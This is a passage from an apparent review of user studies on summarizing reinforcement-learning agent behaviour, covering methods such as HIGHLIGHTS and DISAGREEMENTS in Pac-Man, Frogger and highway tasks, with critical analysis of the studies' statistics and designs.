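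The choice of test states can easily have a much larger effect on results than the choice of summary. In the 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, the method of choosing examples made no significant difference overall, but the share of optimal answers fell from 86% on easy tests to 40% on hard ones.

### How people said they decided

After participants made their predictions, Lage and colleagues asked them how they had decided. One researcher sorted the answers into imitation, goal inference or neither, and a second checked the sorting.

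In the HIV domain, 78% described imitation. One wrote, "Tried to match to a similar patient on the left." Only one person described anything like goal inference. The researchers suggest that people imitate in unfamiliar domains. That is plausible, but participants had little alternative here because the bars and treatments were unnamed. To infer a goal, they would have had to know which bars the agent was meant to raise and how each treatment affected them. A doctor looking at real labels might read the same summary differently.

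In the grid, 27% of answers described goal inference, 15% described imitation, and the rest were too vague to classify. A typical goal-inferrer wrote, "The agent chooses the shortest path to the nearest blue square." Goal-inferrers averaged 0.66 accuracy, or about six right answers out of nine, while imitators averaged 0.27, or between two and three (p < 0.001). Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, also concludes that the best way to teach people about an agent probably depends on the domain.

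The study doesn't show whether teaching people to look for goals would help, because the researchers didn't assign anyone a strategy. Participants described their reasoning only after making their predictions, and those who had noticed that the arrows led to blue tiles naturally mentioned it. Others may have looked for a goal, failed to find one, and copied nearby arrows instead. Struggling with the task would then have led them to imitate, rather than the reverse. More attentive participants may also have been more likely both to spot the goal and to answer carefully. Testing whether the strategy itself helps would require telling randomly chosen participants to infer a goal and the others to match similar states.

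The comparison is small as well. It covers 20 goal-inferrers and 11 imitators, although the appendix labels 14 answers as imitation.

Goal-inferrers did equally well with either summary, which is harder to reconcile with the matching theory. The simulated goal-inference reader got all nine test states right with the goal-inference summary and only two with the imitation summary. By a count of the answers in the appendix, 12 of the human goal-inferrers had seen the goal-inference summary and eight the imitation one. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it should have detected one as large as the simulated gap. People may need less evidence than the model. A few arrows pointing at blue tiles, with a stop sign on one of them, are enough to suggest a goal to a person who expects agents to have one.

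People also used information that the models ignored. Some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, even though the instructions said that it navigated only by tile color. In the HIV task, some compared the heights of individual bars, while others compared the overall shape of the chart. Lage and colleagues conclude that a good reader model must also capture which features people pay attention to, and they propose involving people in selecting summaries.

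### Letting people choose their own examples

One way around the problem is to let readers ask for what they need. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) compared three ways of choosing up to 25 examples, each showing one state and the robot's action. In the first, a 2017 method by Huang and colleagues chose all the examples. In the second, participants set up scenes themselves and asked what the robot would do. In the third, a hybrid, participants divided the 25 between their own scenes and examples that a new algorithm chose.

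Twenty-four people learned about a rescue robot, a robot navigating a room and a recycling robot, using a different method for each. They then answered 20 multiple-choice questions per robot about its next action. Half the questions used random states and half used states the researchers picked. Participants got 75% right on average.

Qian and Unhelkar say that the hybrid outperformed the examples chosen entirely by algorithm. The largest gap they report was 90% against 68%, for the recycling robot, but only eight people used each method with each robot. Across all three robots, the method had no significant effect on action prediction (p = 0.17). The two methods also used different selection algorithms, so even a reliable gap wouldn't show how much asking questions helped.

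People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those with the hybrid. If larger studies confirm this, algorithms that select examples may add little for users who are free to ask. But users can't always ask, and they won't ask about a dangerous situation they have never thought of.

Of the three robots, the navigation robot gave people the most trouble, even though it has only 400 states, partly because it sometimes drove backward. The recycling robot has about 80,000 states, yet many participants found it intuitive. Qian and Unhelkar attribute this to familiarity. Participants may therefore have gotten some answers right by using common sense about recycling rather than the examples, but without a group that saw no examples, we can't tell how many.

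A later experiment had the opposite problem, because its scores were too high to compare. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training Environments*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) taught 24 people about a robot that sorts blocks by height and color. One group trained with a simulation, and the other could also use the real robot. Both groups asked for roughly 50 simulated examples on average, and they scored 97% and 100% on questions about ordinary scenes. The researchers showed that these scores were above 80% (p < 0.001), a threshold taken from earlier simulated tasks. This is a weaker test than a comparison with people who had no summary, though it's hard to see how anyone could guess that this robot prefers tall red blocks to tall green ones.

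In *PPS* (2024), Qian, Huang and Unhelkar tested a program that uses short quizzes to estimate what each person believes about a robot, then chooses examples to correct those beliefs. Thirty students first learned one policy. The researchers then told them that a software update might have changed the robot and showed them six examples of its new behavior. The 15 students who saw personalized examples predicted actions better in both tasks than the 15 who saw generic ones, but the researchers report no significance test, and groups this small often differ by chance.

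### Knowing the goal, or seeing the whole policy

Qian and colleagues also ran a preliminary study that comes close to a missing comparison. They told 33 people the robot's goal in words, showed them no examples of its behavior in the task, and asked for 12 predictions per task. For the rescue robot, which had to do four jobs in a fixed order, people got an average of 9.09 predictions right (76%). For the navigation robot, which had to reach the closest door but avoid door 4, they averaged 5.97 (50%). Guessing at random among the five possible actions would give an average of 2.4 correct predictions.

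Qian and colleagues conclude that describing the goal is not enough and that people need policy summaries. The navigation score supports the first claim, but the study could not test the second because it had no group that saw examples and answered the same questions. Some of the mistakes may have come from details that the goal does not determine. When the rescue robot had to go both up and right, it always went right first, even if both orders were equally good. Readers cannot infer this habit from the goal, but they could pick it up by copying examples. Inferring the goal and copying examples may therefore complement each other, and a summary built purely for goal inference could leave out habits that matter for predicting the next action.

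Telling people the goal can also be combined with showing them examples. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward function. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) examine that combination in *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*.

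People who can see the whole policy don't have to generalize. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) displayed a maze agent's policy as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. Participants could look at the tree while predicting the agent's action in a marked position. They were right 72% to 92% of the time, depending on the kind and size of tree, compared with 20% by chance.

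Those scores are about twice the 37% and 38% in Lage and colleagues' grid. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing practice questions. Still, it suggests that Lage and colleagues' participants had more trouble extending a summary to new states than with the prediction task itself. The higher scores also show that people make mistakes even when the answer is on the screen.

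The experiment mainly tested a way of shortening the description. Participants memorized the simple rule of an agent called Alice, and some of the trees then gave the new agent's action only where it differed from hers. These contrastive trees did not significantly change accuracy. People answered faster with complete trees when both kinds were large (p < 0.001) or when the complete tree was smaller (p = 0.004). When the contrastive tree was smaller, people were about equally fast with both (p = 0.68), so the effort of recalling Alice's rule may have canceled out the benefit of a shorter tree. The largest trees had only ten endpoints, and the researchers built the policies from simple random rules instead of training agents. Few trained agents' policies would fit into a tree that small without losing some of the agents' behavior.

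## Choosing the better of two agents

Choosing the better of two agents requires less of a viewer than predicting what either will do, and the chance level is easier to interpret. Common sense can help people guess a car's next action, but not which of two unnamed agents they have never watched is better. Without a summary they would be right 50% of the time, so any accuracy above that must come from the clips.

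The task is somewhat artificial because researchers can only mark an answer right or wrong if they have already measured how well both agents perform, and they could tell people those scores instead. In their HIGHLIGHTS study, Amir and Amir left the score out of the clips so that participants would judge the agents' behavior. Someone choosing a self-driving car may have no single score to go by, since some buyers care more about speed and others more about caution.

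### Three Pac-Man agents

In the version of Ms. Pacman that Amir and Amir used, the player earns 10 points for eating a small pellet, 50 for a power pellet and 200 for a ghost. A power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a short time, so a skilled player lets the ghosts come close, eats a power pellet and then eats the ghosts.

The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. They expected the two weaker agents to be the hardest pair to tell apart because their scores differ by only 470 points. They expected the middle and best agents (1,094 points apart) to be moderately hard to tell apart, and the worst and best (1,564 points apart) to be easy.

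Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk read a tutorial and passed a quiz on the rules. They then saw two agents' summaries side by side, both made by the same method and each containing five clips. They picked the agent they wanted to play on their behalf, explained why, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each correct choice earned 10 cents on top of a base payment of $1.50. Every participant judged all three pairs with all three summary methods, in random order, so differences between methods can't come from one group being more attentive than another.

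The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with random clips and with first clips, which show the start of the agent's run. The second had 48 participants and replaced first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which avoids similar clips. The table gives the odds ratios for a correct choice. To illustrate their size, the last column shows what share of choices would be correct with the better method if a hypothetical 60% were correct with the other.

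| Experiment | Comparison | Pairs of agents | Odds ratio | Share right, if 60% with the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | All three | 12.09 | 95% |
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | All three | 2.38 | 78% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | All three | 3.06 | 82% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | All three | 5.15 | 89% |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | Hard pair only | 4.2 | 86% |

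HIGHLIGHTS had a very large advantage over first clips, but random clips are the more demanding comparison. By the researchers' own scale, its advantage over random clips was small in the first experiment and just reached medium in the second. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's advantage over random clips just reached large.

Amir and Amir report the wrong p-value for the comparison of HIGHLIGHTS with random clips in the first experiment. They give p = 0.001 for a chi-squared statistic of 6.93, but that statistic corresponds to p ≈ 0.008. Elsewhere in the paper, they give p = 0.008 for a nearly identical statistic of 6.96. The result is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than p = 0.001 would indicate. The second experiment supports the result, with p < 0.001.

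All participants apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS clips of the same three agents, so the results, like those of Lage and colleagues' study, provide little evidence about other summaries made by the same algorithm.

### Where the advantage disappeared

In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips significantly only for the medium pair. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents were too similar for people to tell apart with any summary, while the worst and best were so different that random clips were enough.

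If 90% of people choose correctly between a very good agent and a very bad one after watching random clips, a perfect summary can add only ten percentage points. If two agents behave almost identically, people may still choose correctly only about half the time after watching five clips of each, however the researchers select the clips. A study with forty people per method, each making one choice, is too small to detect a modest improvement reliably, so a summary can seem useless for both easy and hard pairs even if it helps a little with each.

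The effects missing from the first experiment were probably too small to detect rather than absent. In the second experiment, the researchers found no sign that the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips depended on the pair of agents, and when they combined the data from both experiments, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV led to significantly more correct choices than plain HIGHLIGHTS for the hard pair (p = 0.007), but not for the other two pairs. Participants who saw plain HIGHLIGHTS did worse on the hard pair than those in the first experiment, so the second group may have been less attentive. But the same people also judged the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, and the difference between the two methods remained significant when the researchers added the earlier HIGHLIGHTS data.

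Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries often explained their choices by mentioning a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent, or one in which the middle agent ate ghosts. These reasons are sensible, but a single capture is weak evidence of how often an agent gets caught, and even a good Pac-Man player usually loses to the ghosts eventually. Amir and Amir therefore recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

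First clips misled people most when they chose between the worst and best agents, which should have been the easiest choice. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game. One participant predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game before the weaker agent's. The HIGHLIGHTS clips showed the best agent escaping from ghosts and then eating a power pellet to hunt them, but its first clips didn't. A passenger could make the same mistake by judging a self-driving car on its first few minutes, if the car's style is unfamiliar and nothing difficult has happened yet.

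### Good agents that look bad in separate clips

Amir and Amir suggested at the end of their paper that people comparing two agents might learn more from states where the agents act differently. Amitai and Amir developed this idea and published two experiments on it in 2022. They argue that separate summaries can fail in two ways. The summaries of two good agents may show the same important states and the same actions, and so look alike even if the agents act differently in many other states. If the summaries instead show different situations, viewers can't tell what either agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

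The first experiment used Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river by jumping between floating logs. All three agents could play reasonably well:

| Agent | Training games | Difference from the others | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | None | 110,000 |
| Limited vision | 2,000 | Perceives approaching cars less well | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | Half the training | 50,000 |

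The researchers randomly divided 74 people between HIGHLIGHTS and the new method, DISAGREEMENTS. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents and earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Before the experiment, the researchers had checked that HIGHLIGHTS summaries could help people compare Frogger agents of very different skill.

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries had trouble choosing the better agent, even when one was the expert. Their explanations suggest that this was partly because of a clip in which the expert jumped back and forth between logs. Participants thought this meant it couldn't make up its mind. One wrote that the expert "seems very indecisive" while the mid-range agent appeared to have a plan.

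This result shows that a large difference in average score doesn't guarantee a visible difference in five short clips. The Frogger expert scored more than twice as much as the mid-range agent, but people still struggled to tell them apart using clips that an algorithm had selected for their importance. The best Pac-Man agent scored 69% more than the worst, and random clips were apparently enough to reveal the difference. Scores in different games aren't directly comparable, so this comparison is only a rough guide. The Frogger clips were also ten states long, a quarter of the length of the Pac-Man clips, which may have made it harder to see what an agent was trying to do.

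### Running two agents from the same state

DISAGREEMENTS makes one summary for two agents. It runs one of them, the leader, in a simulator and asks the other, the disagreer, what it would do in every state the leader reaches. Whenever the two choose different actions, the algorithm does the following:

1. It records the state and lets the disagreer act on its own for a few steps, five in Frogger and ten on the highway.
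2. It returns the simulation to the state where the agents disagreed.
3. It continues with the leader until the next disagreement.

After ten simulated games, the algorithm swaps the two agents' roles and starts again, because the leader determines which states come up. The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which is possible in a game but not with a real car on the road.

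Two agents can disagree thousands of times, so the algorithm also has to decide which disagreements matter. A different action isn't enough, since one car may overtake on the left and another on the right and both end up in the same place. The algorithm instead compares the states that the agents reach a few steps later. Q-values from two agents may be on different scales, so it first converts each agent's values to a range from 0 to 1:

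$$Q'(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)-\min Q}{\max Q-\min Q}$$

Here min Q and max Q are the lowest and highest Q-values for that agent over all states and actions. An agent's value for a state is its highest converted Q-value there, and V(s) is the sum of the two agents' values. If the leader reaches state s_L and the disagreer reaches s_D, the importance of their disagreement is

$$I=\left|V(s_L)-V(s_D)\right|$$

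As an invented example, suppose one agent's frog reaches a safe log and the other's is about to drift off the screen. The agents value the safe position at 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 1.5, and the dangerous one at 0.2 and 0.3, a total of 0.5. The importance is the difference, 1.0, so this disagreement is a strong candidate for the summary. If both frogs reach equally good logs, the importance is close to zero.

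The algorithm removes clips that overlap too much, and the summary shows the five most important disagreements that remain. Both agents appear on screen at once in different colors, so viewers can watch them diverge and see where each ends up.

### Better choices for all three Frogger pairs

People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries chose the better agent significantly more often for every pair of agents. In the first version of the paper (2021), Amitai and Amir also report effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations, which equal the difference between the two groups' success rates when every answer is either right or wrong.

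| Pair | Lead of the better agent in average score | Gain over HIGHLIGHTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 100% | About 49 percentage points | 0.000016 |
| Expert and mid-range | 120% | About 49 percentage points | 0.000017 |
| Limited vision and mid-range | 10% | About 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

All three results remain significant after a standard correction for making three comparisons. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the 49-point gap when the expert was in the pair means that at most 51% of the HIGHLIGHTS group chose correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

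However, the two largest gains are not independent evidence. HIGHLIGHTS makes one summary per agent, so the clip of the expert jumping between logs presumably appeared in both of the expert's comparisons. If that clip lowered the HIGHLIGHTS scores, it did so in both. A different set of clips might have produced much smaller gains.

The third pair didn't include the expert, so its gain of 24 points may be closer to what the method usually adds. But the right answer is also least certain for this pair. The limited-vision agent led by only 5,000 points on average over ten games per agent, and the researchers don't report how much the scores varied from game to game. If the scores varied a lot, another ten games could have reversed the order.

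The experiment also changed several things at once, any of which could have helped the DISAGREEMENTS group. DISAGREEMENTS selects different states from HIGHLIGHTS, starts both agents from the same position and shows them together. Its participants also watched two summaries, one with each agent as the leader, so they saw each agent in ten clips, while the HIGHLIGHTS group saw each agent in five. The study had no group that saw both agents starting from randomly chosen disagreements, which would have tested whether the importance formula contributes anything. It also had no group that saw random clips of each agent. The researchers relied on a finding by Huber and colleagues that HIGHLIGHTS summaries beat random ones, but an average advantage in another study doesn't show that these Frogger summaries were better than random.

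### Telling driving styles apart

In their second experiment, Amitai and Amir asked about agents with different rewards. The agents were three cars on a simulated highway, and all earned rewards for avoiding collisions. One also earned rewards for driving fast with a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from the nearest cars, and the third for driving fast in the right-hand lane, which was at the bottom of the screen.

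Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary. They compared the right-lane car with each of the other two and answered two questions per pair about which car showed a trait more strongly. The researchers left out the remaining pair because both cars earned reward for keeping their distance.

People gave significantly more correct answers for the right-lane car and the distance-keeping car with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014). Most of this difference came from one question on which people did badly with HIGHLIGHTS. Every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping car happened to show it in the bottom lane, so viewers had good reason to think it preferred that lane.

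DISAGREEMENTS gave no significant gain for the other pair, and people did somewhat worse with it on one question (p = 0.187). This time its clips were the misleading ones. The car that favored a clear lane happened to have no traffic in its lane, so it drove faster than the right-lane car and looked less careful about its distance.

Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for showing differences in behavior, but the experiment is too small to establish that. A nonsignificant difference among 45 people doesn't rule out a real disadvantage for DISAGREEMENTS, and the significant result depends heavily on one unrepresentative set of clips.

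The formula for ranking disagreements may also suit this task less well. It gives a high value when both agents rate the same final position as better, which works if they share a goal and differ in skill. But suppose a fast car ends up close behind another vehicle while a cautious car hangs back, and each values its own position at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3. Both positions total 1.2, so the disagreement's importance is zero. The algorithm would rank it last, even though it would clearly show the difference in driving style. The researchers didn't test whether this affected their highway summaries. Ranking disagreements by how much each agent prefers its own position might work better when the agents have different goals.

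*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) compares an adaptive search for informative clips with passive viewing (N-first). When participants saw one contrasting summary of two robots, they identified the better one with high accuracy after the adaptive search and moderate accuracy after passive viewing. Accuracy fell with both methods when participants had to rank three robots from summaries of pairs. With passive viewing, fewer than a third got the order right, compared with one in six by guessing.

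Accuracy inevitably declines somewhat when people rank more than two agents, because a correct ranking requires every pair to be in the right order. If someone judges each of three pairs correctly 70% of the time, and the judgments are independent, all three will be right only 34% of the time. A summary that is good enough for choosing between two products may therefore be much less useful for choosing from a longer list.

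### Confidence that doesn't follow accuracy

People usually have to decide for themselves whether they have seen enough of an agent to choose, and in these experiments their confidence was a poor guide. For the medium Pac-Man pair in the first experiment, people chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved their choices but did not change their confidence.

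Confidence sometimes rose without a clear improvement in accuracy. For the easy pair in the second experiment, people were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.001), but their choices weren't significantly better. For the hard pair, both confidence and accuracy improved. The first experiment's remaining comparisons with random clips are hard to interpret. The paper reports that people were more confident with random clips for the easy pair, then reports the opposite for the same pair, so one of the labels must be wrong.

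Amir and Amir suspect that people feel confident because they don't know what a short summary has left out. For example, someone who watches five clips of a car driving well can't tell that it runs a red light in a sixth clip that the summary omits.

Participants' opinions of the summaries were also a less sensitive measure than their performance. In the first Pac-Man experiment, participants tended to find HIGHLIGHTS more helpful than random or first clips, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. This may be because the best agent had more skills to show, or because the weaker agents' Q-values were less accurate, which made the algorithm worse at finding their important moments.

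Participants' confidence reflected their accuracy least in Frogger. Amitai and Amir found no significant difference in confidence or satisfaction between the two groups, even though one group's success rate was about 49 percentage points higher for two of the three pairs of agents. The highway study also found no significant difference in either. Most of its participants considered the two methods equally beneficial. Among the rest, more found DISAGREEMENTS helpful, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasant to watch.

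Similarly, in the robot-ranking study, 80% of participants agreed after passive viewing that it was easy to tell which of their two lowest-ranked robots was better, even though fewer than a third had ranked all three correctly.

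## Recognizing what an agent is trying to do

Someone who relies on an agent often needs to know what it is trying to do, as well as whether it performs better than another agent. A passenger may want to know whether a car prioritizes speed over keeping its distance, and an engineer may want to check that a robot is pursuing the goal its designers intended. Two studies tested whether clips chosen by importance help people recognize the goals of agents trained on different rewards.

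### Three Pac-Man agents with different rewards

Huber and colleagues (2021) trained three agents to play the Atari version of Ms. Pacman. The regular agent was rewarded with the game's own points, so it could earn more by hunting ghosts after a power pill turned them blue and edible. The power-pill agent was rewarded only for eating power pills. The ghost-fearing agent received the game's usual points, with an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

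The study divided 134 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk into four groups. Huber and colleagues report 33 or 34 people per group in a shorter 2022 version of the paper. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries and two saw random summaries. Each summary had five clips, each showing a selected state with the ten states before and after it. The researchers made ten random summaries and spread them among the participants so that one unusually good or bad set of clips couldn't decide the result. They made only one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary per agent.

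One group of each kind also saw saliency maps, which are green overlays marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision. The overlays help check whether summaries still benefit people when the clips are shown differently.

After watching an agent's clips, participants described its strategy and selected up to three objects that they thought were most important to it. Two of the researchers had assigned points to each object before the study began:

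| Object selected | Power-pill agent | Regular agent | Ghost-fearing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power pill | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Normal pill | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ordinary ghost | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Blue ghost | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cherry | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Selecting Pac-Man earned a point for each agent because all three rely on its position. Anyone who selected more than three objects for an agent scored zero for that agent. The highest possible total for the three agents was 7, and someone who picked three objects at random for each agent would average about −0.25.

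Participants also compared pairs of agents and chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average score in the recorded games.

| Task | Overlays? | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy score, out of 7 | No | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.008 |
| Strategy score, out of 7 | Yes | 2.55 | 0.73 | 0.00003 |
| Correct choices of agent | No | 70% | 54% | 0.014 |
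| Correct choices of agent | Yes | 71% | 65% | 0.180 |

Huber and colleagues don't say whether their tests were one-sided, meaning that they tested for a difference only in the predicted direction. The tests almost certainly were one-sided, since one comparison that went against the prediction has a p-value of 0.965. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values for the results without overlays, to 0.016 for strategy and 0.028 for choosing an agent, which are both still below 0.05.

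### How well people understood the strategies

The strategy result is the stronger of the two because it held with and without overlays. The gap was wider with overlays, but only because people who saw random clips did worse. The two HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups scored almost the same.

All four groups did poorly in absolute terms. Someone who ignored the videos and selected only Pac-Man for every agent would score 3, more than any group's average, and someone who selected Pac-Man and blue ghosts every time would score 4. The average participant therefore lost more points for selecting wrong objects than they gained from noticing anything specific about the agents.

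The total score also combines knowledge of what the agent wants with knowledge of what information it uses. Huber and colleagues therefore counted separately how often people identified each agent's specific goal. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups did so more often than the random groups, both when selecting objects and when describing strategies in their own words. Their higher scores therefore probably did not come only from selecting Pac-Man more often.

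The benefit may arise because HIGHLIGHTS-DIV favors states with large gaps between Q-values, which tend to occur when the agent's own reward is at stake. For the power-pill agent, these states will often be near a power pill. Random clips mostly show Pac-Man moving through corridors and eating normal pills, which all three agents do.

### Choosing an agent after learning its strategy

Without overlays, people who saw random clips chose the better agent an average of 1.63 times out of three. Guessing would give 1.5, which is within the 95% confidence interval of 1.34 to 1.91, so the random clips may not have helped them choose. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries averaged 2.1, with an interval of 1.83 to 2.33. Based on these averages, the odds ratio is about 2, much smaller than the 5.15 that Amir and Amir found for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with their own Pac-Man agents.

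The advantage was no longer significant with overlays, because the random group did better (65% instead of 54%) while the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group stayed at about 70%. The overlays may have helped people who had little other information, but that improvement could also be due to chance (p = 0.062, or about 0.12 if two-sided). The intervals around these averages are wide enough that the true benefit of the summary could be the same with and without overlays.

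To choose an agent, people must recognize its strategy and then judge how well that strategy works. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) found that recognizing a strategy doesn't guarantee judging it well. They showed people five still images per agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the agent's action written above each. Some participants also saw versions of the images that a program had altered to show what would have made the agent act differently.

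Participants earned a point for each of three agents if they selected the agent's main object and no other object except Pac-Man. Those who saw plain images averaged 0.8 out of 3, and those who saw the new method's altered images averaged 1.65 (p = 0.001). But the second group was no better at choosing which agent would score more points or survive longer. The researchers suggest that people often assume a Pac-Man player who survives longer will score more. An aggressive player can score more by eating blue ghosts, so a viewer may correctly identify an agent as cautious and then wrongly choose it as the higher scorer.

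### Judging which rewards matter more to an agent

Agents often pursue several goals at once, so Septon and colleagues asked people to compare an agent's priorities in a highway study and a Pac-Man study. After exclusions, the highway study had 127 participants and the Pac-Man study had 159. The work appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in conference proceedings in 2023.

The four highway cars earned different rewards for three kinds of driving:

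| Car | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Being in the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

All four also received a penalty of 3 for crashing, which ended the run and any chance of further reward. Participants saw two kinds of reward at a time and said which one the car prioritized, or whether it prioritized both equally. Random guessing among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time.

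Participants in the Pac-Man study answered similar questions about normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts. The correct answers are less certain because the researchers couldn't read them directly from the rewards. For example, one agent gave equal weight to every part of the game's reward but concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them. The researchers instead judged each agent's preferences from its Q-values and actions over several full games. Some questions are also hard to answer from behavior alone. An agent that pursues blue ghosts must eat power pills to get them, so a viewer could reasonably think the power pills are its goal.

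The comparison groups saw frequent states, sampled the same way as the random summaries in the earlier study. Septon and colleagues made ten such summaries for each highway car and five for each Pac-Man agent.

The HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people judge the Pac-Man agents' priorities (one-sided p = 0.002) but made no significant difference for the cars.

### Why the highway summaries may have failed

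Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway offers little room for agents to behave differently. But the cars did have different priorities, and the highway clips may have shown them poorly. The clips came from states with the largest gap between the best and worst actions, and the worst action is often a crash. The clips therefore probably show many near-collisions, which every car tries to avoid, whether it prioritizes speed or the right-hand lane.

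Routine driving may reveal more about a car's priorities. A preference for the right-most lane shows whenever the car can choose its lane freely, so clips of common situations should show it well. In Pac-Man, chasing a blue ghost is less common, so random clips can easily miss it. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the studies also differed in other ways. For example, the Pac-Man summaries used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, while the highway summaries apparently used plain HIGHLIGHTS. The result is weak evidence that importance-based clips can't help people understand cars.

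Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, had a related problem with the same highway simulator. They wanted to show what would happen if a car took its second-best action instead of its best. When they chose states by differences in Q-values, the car usually returned to its original path almost immediately, so the two videos looked nearly identical. They instead ranked moments much as DISAGREEMENTS does, by comparing the states the car would reach seven steps after each choice.

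Even with this selection method, clips alone didn't teach people much. The 27 people who saw only the clips answered 31% of the questions about priorities correctly, while those who also saw the outcome of the second-best action answered 42% correctly. Amitai and colleagues don't clearly state the chance level, but guessing would give about 33% if there were three possible answers, as in the earlier study. The clips-only group gave the highest average satisfaction rating of the four groups, though the differences weren't significant. The main experiment had no group with random clips, so it can't show whether the selection method helped.

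### When people can see the rewards directly

Septon and colleagues also tested whether a summary still helps when people have a more direct explanation. Their agents learned a separate Q-value for each kind of reward c, and chose the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Two of the four groups in each study saw these separate values as a bar chart, called a reward breakdown. A tall bar for lane changes means much of the car's expected future reward comes from changing lanes. One of the two groups saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and the other saw frequent states.

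People with reward breakdowns judged the agent's priorities better in both domains. They also saw still images instead of videos, so the studies don't isolate the effect of the breakdowns. Both breakdown groups saw stills, so comparing them is a fair test of the choice of states. They did not differ significantly overall in either domain. Septon and colleagues point out that the breakdowns alone almost show the agent's priorities, so it matters less which states people see.

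They suggest that the summary still helped when an agent's priorities were close together, and give results for two such agents:

| Group | Fast and Furious car | Blue-ghost agent in Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states, video | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, video | 26% | 30% |
| Frequent states, reward breakdown | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, reward breakdown | 55% | 31% |

The figures for the blue-ghost agent are the share of people who recognized that it preferred blue ghosts to normal pills. HIGHLIGHTS seems to have helped most in the videos, where it raised this share from 12% to 30%, but 30% is still no better than guessing. People who saw frequent states did much worse than guessing, so those clips probably misled them. They may have seen the agent eat one normal pill after another and concluded that it preferred normal pills.

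The evidence that HIGHLIGHTS adds something to reward breakdowns is weaker. For the car, the confidence intervals of the two breakdown groups overlap (34% to 54% and 41% to 69%). For the blue-ghost agent, the researchers print the same interval, 17% to 46%, for the groups that averaged 20% and 31%. It fits only the second group, so it is probably a copying error in the first. The researchers report no test of the difference between the groups for either agent. They also don't report these figures for the other five agents, and two examples picked from seven could easily show a difference by chance.

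### From knowing the goal to predicting the next action

A person who knows an agent's goal can sometimes predict what it will do next. The ghost-fearing agent will probably go right if a ghost is approaching from the left, but knowing its goal doesn't help much when no ghosts are nearby.

Knowing the order of an agent's priorities may not be enough to predict its actions either, because they depend on how much more one reward is worth than another. Suppose a car has time either to speed up once or to change lanes twice. If speeding up earns 8 points and each lane change earns 5, it should change lanes twice for 10 points. If each lane change earns only 1 point, it should speed up. Speeding up is worth more than a single lane change in both cases, so a participant could answer the priority question correctly for both and still predict the wrong action in one.

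People can know an agent's exact rewards and still not know its habits and mistakes. In Qian and colleagues' study, people who knew only the navigation robot's goal predicted just half of its actions. In Lage and colleagues' study, participants who inferred the agent's goal predicted better than those who imitated its behavior, though possibly for other reasons.

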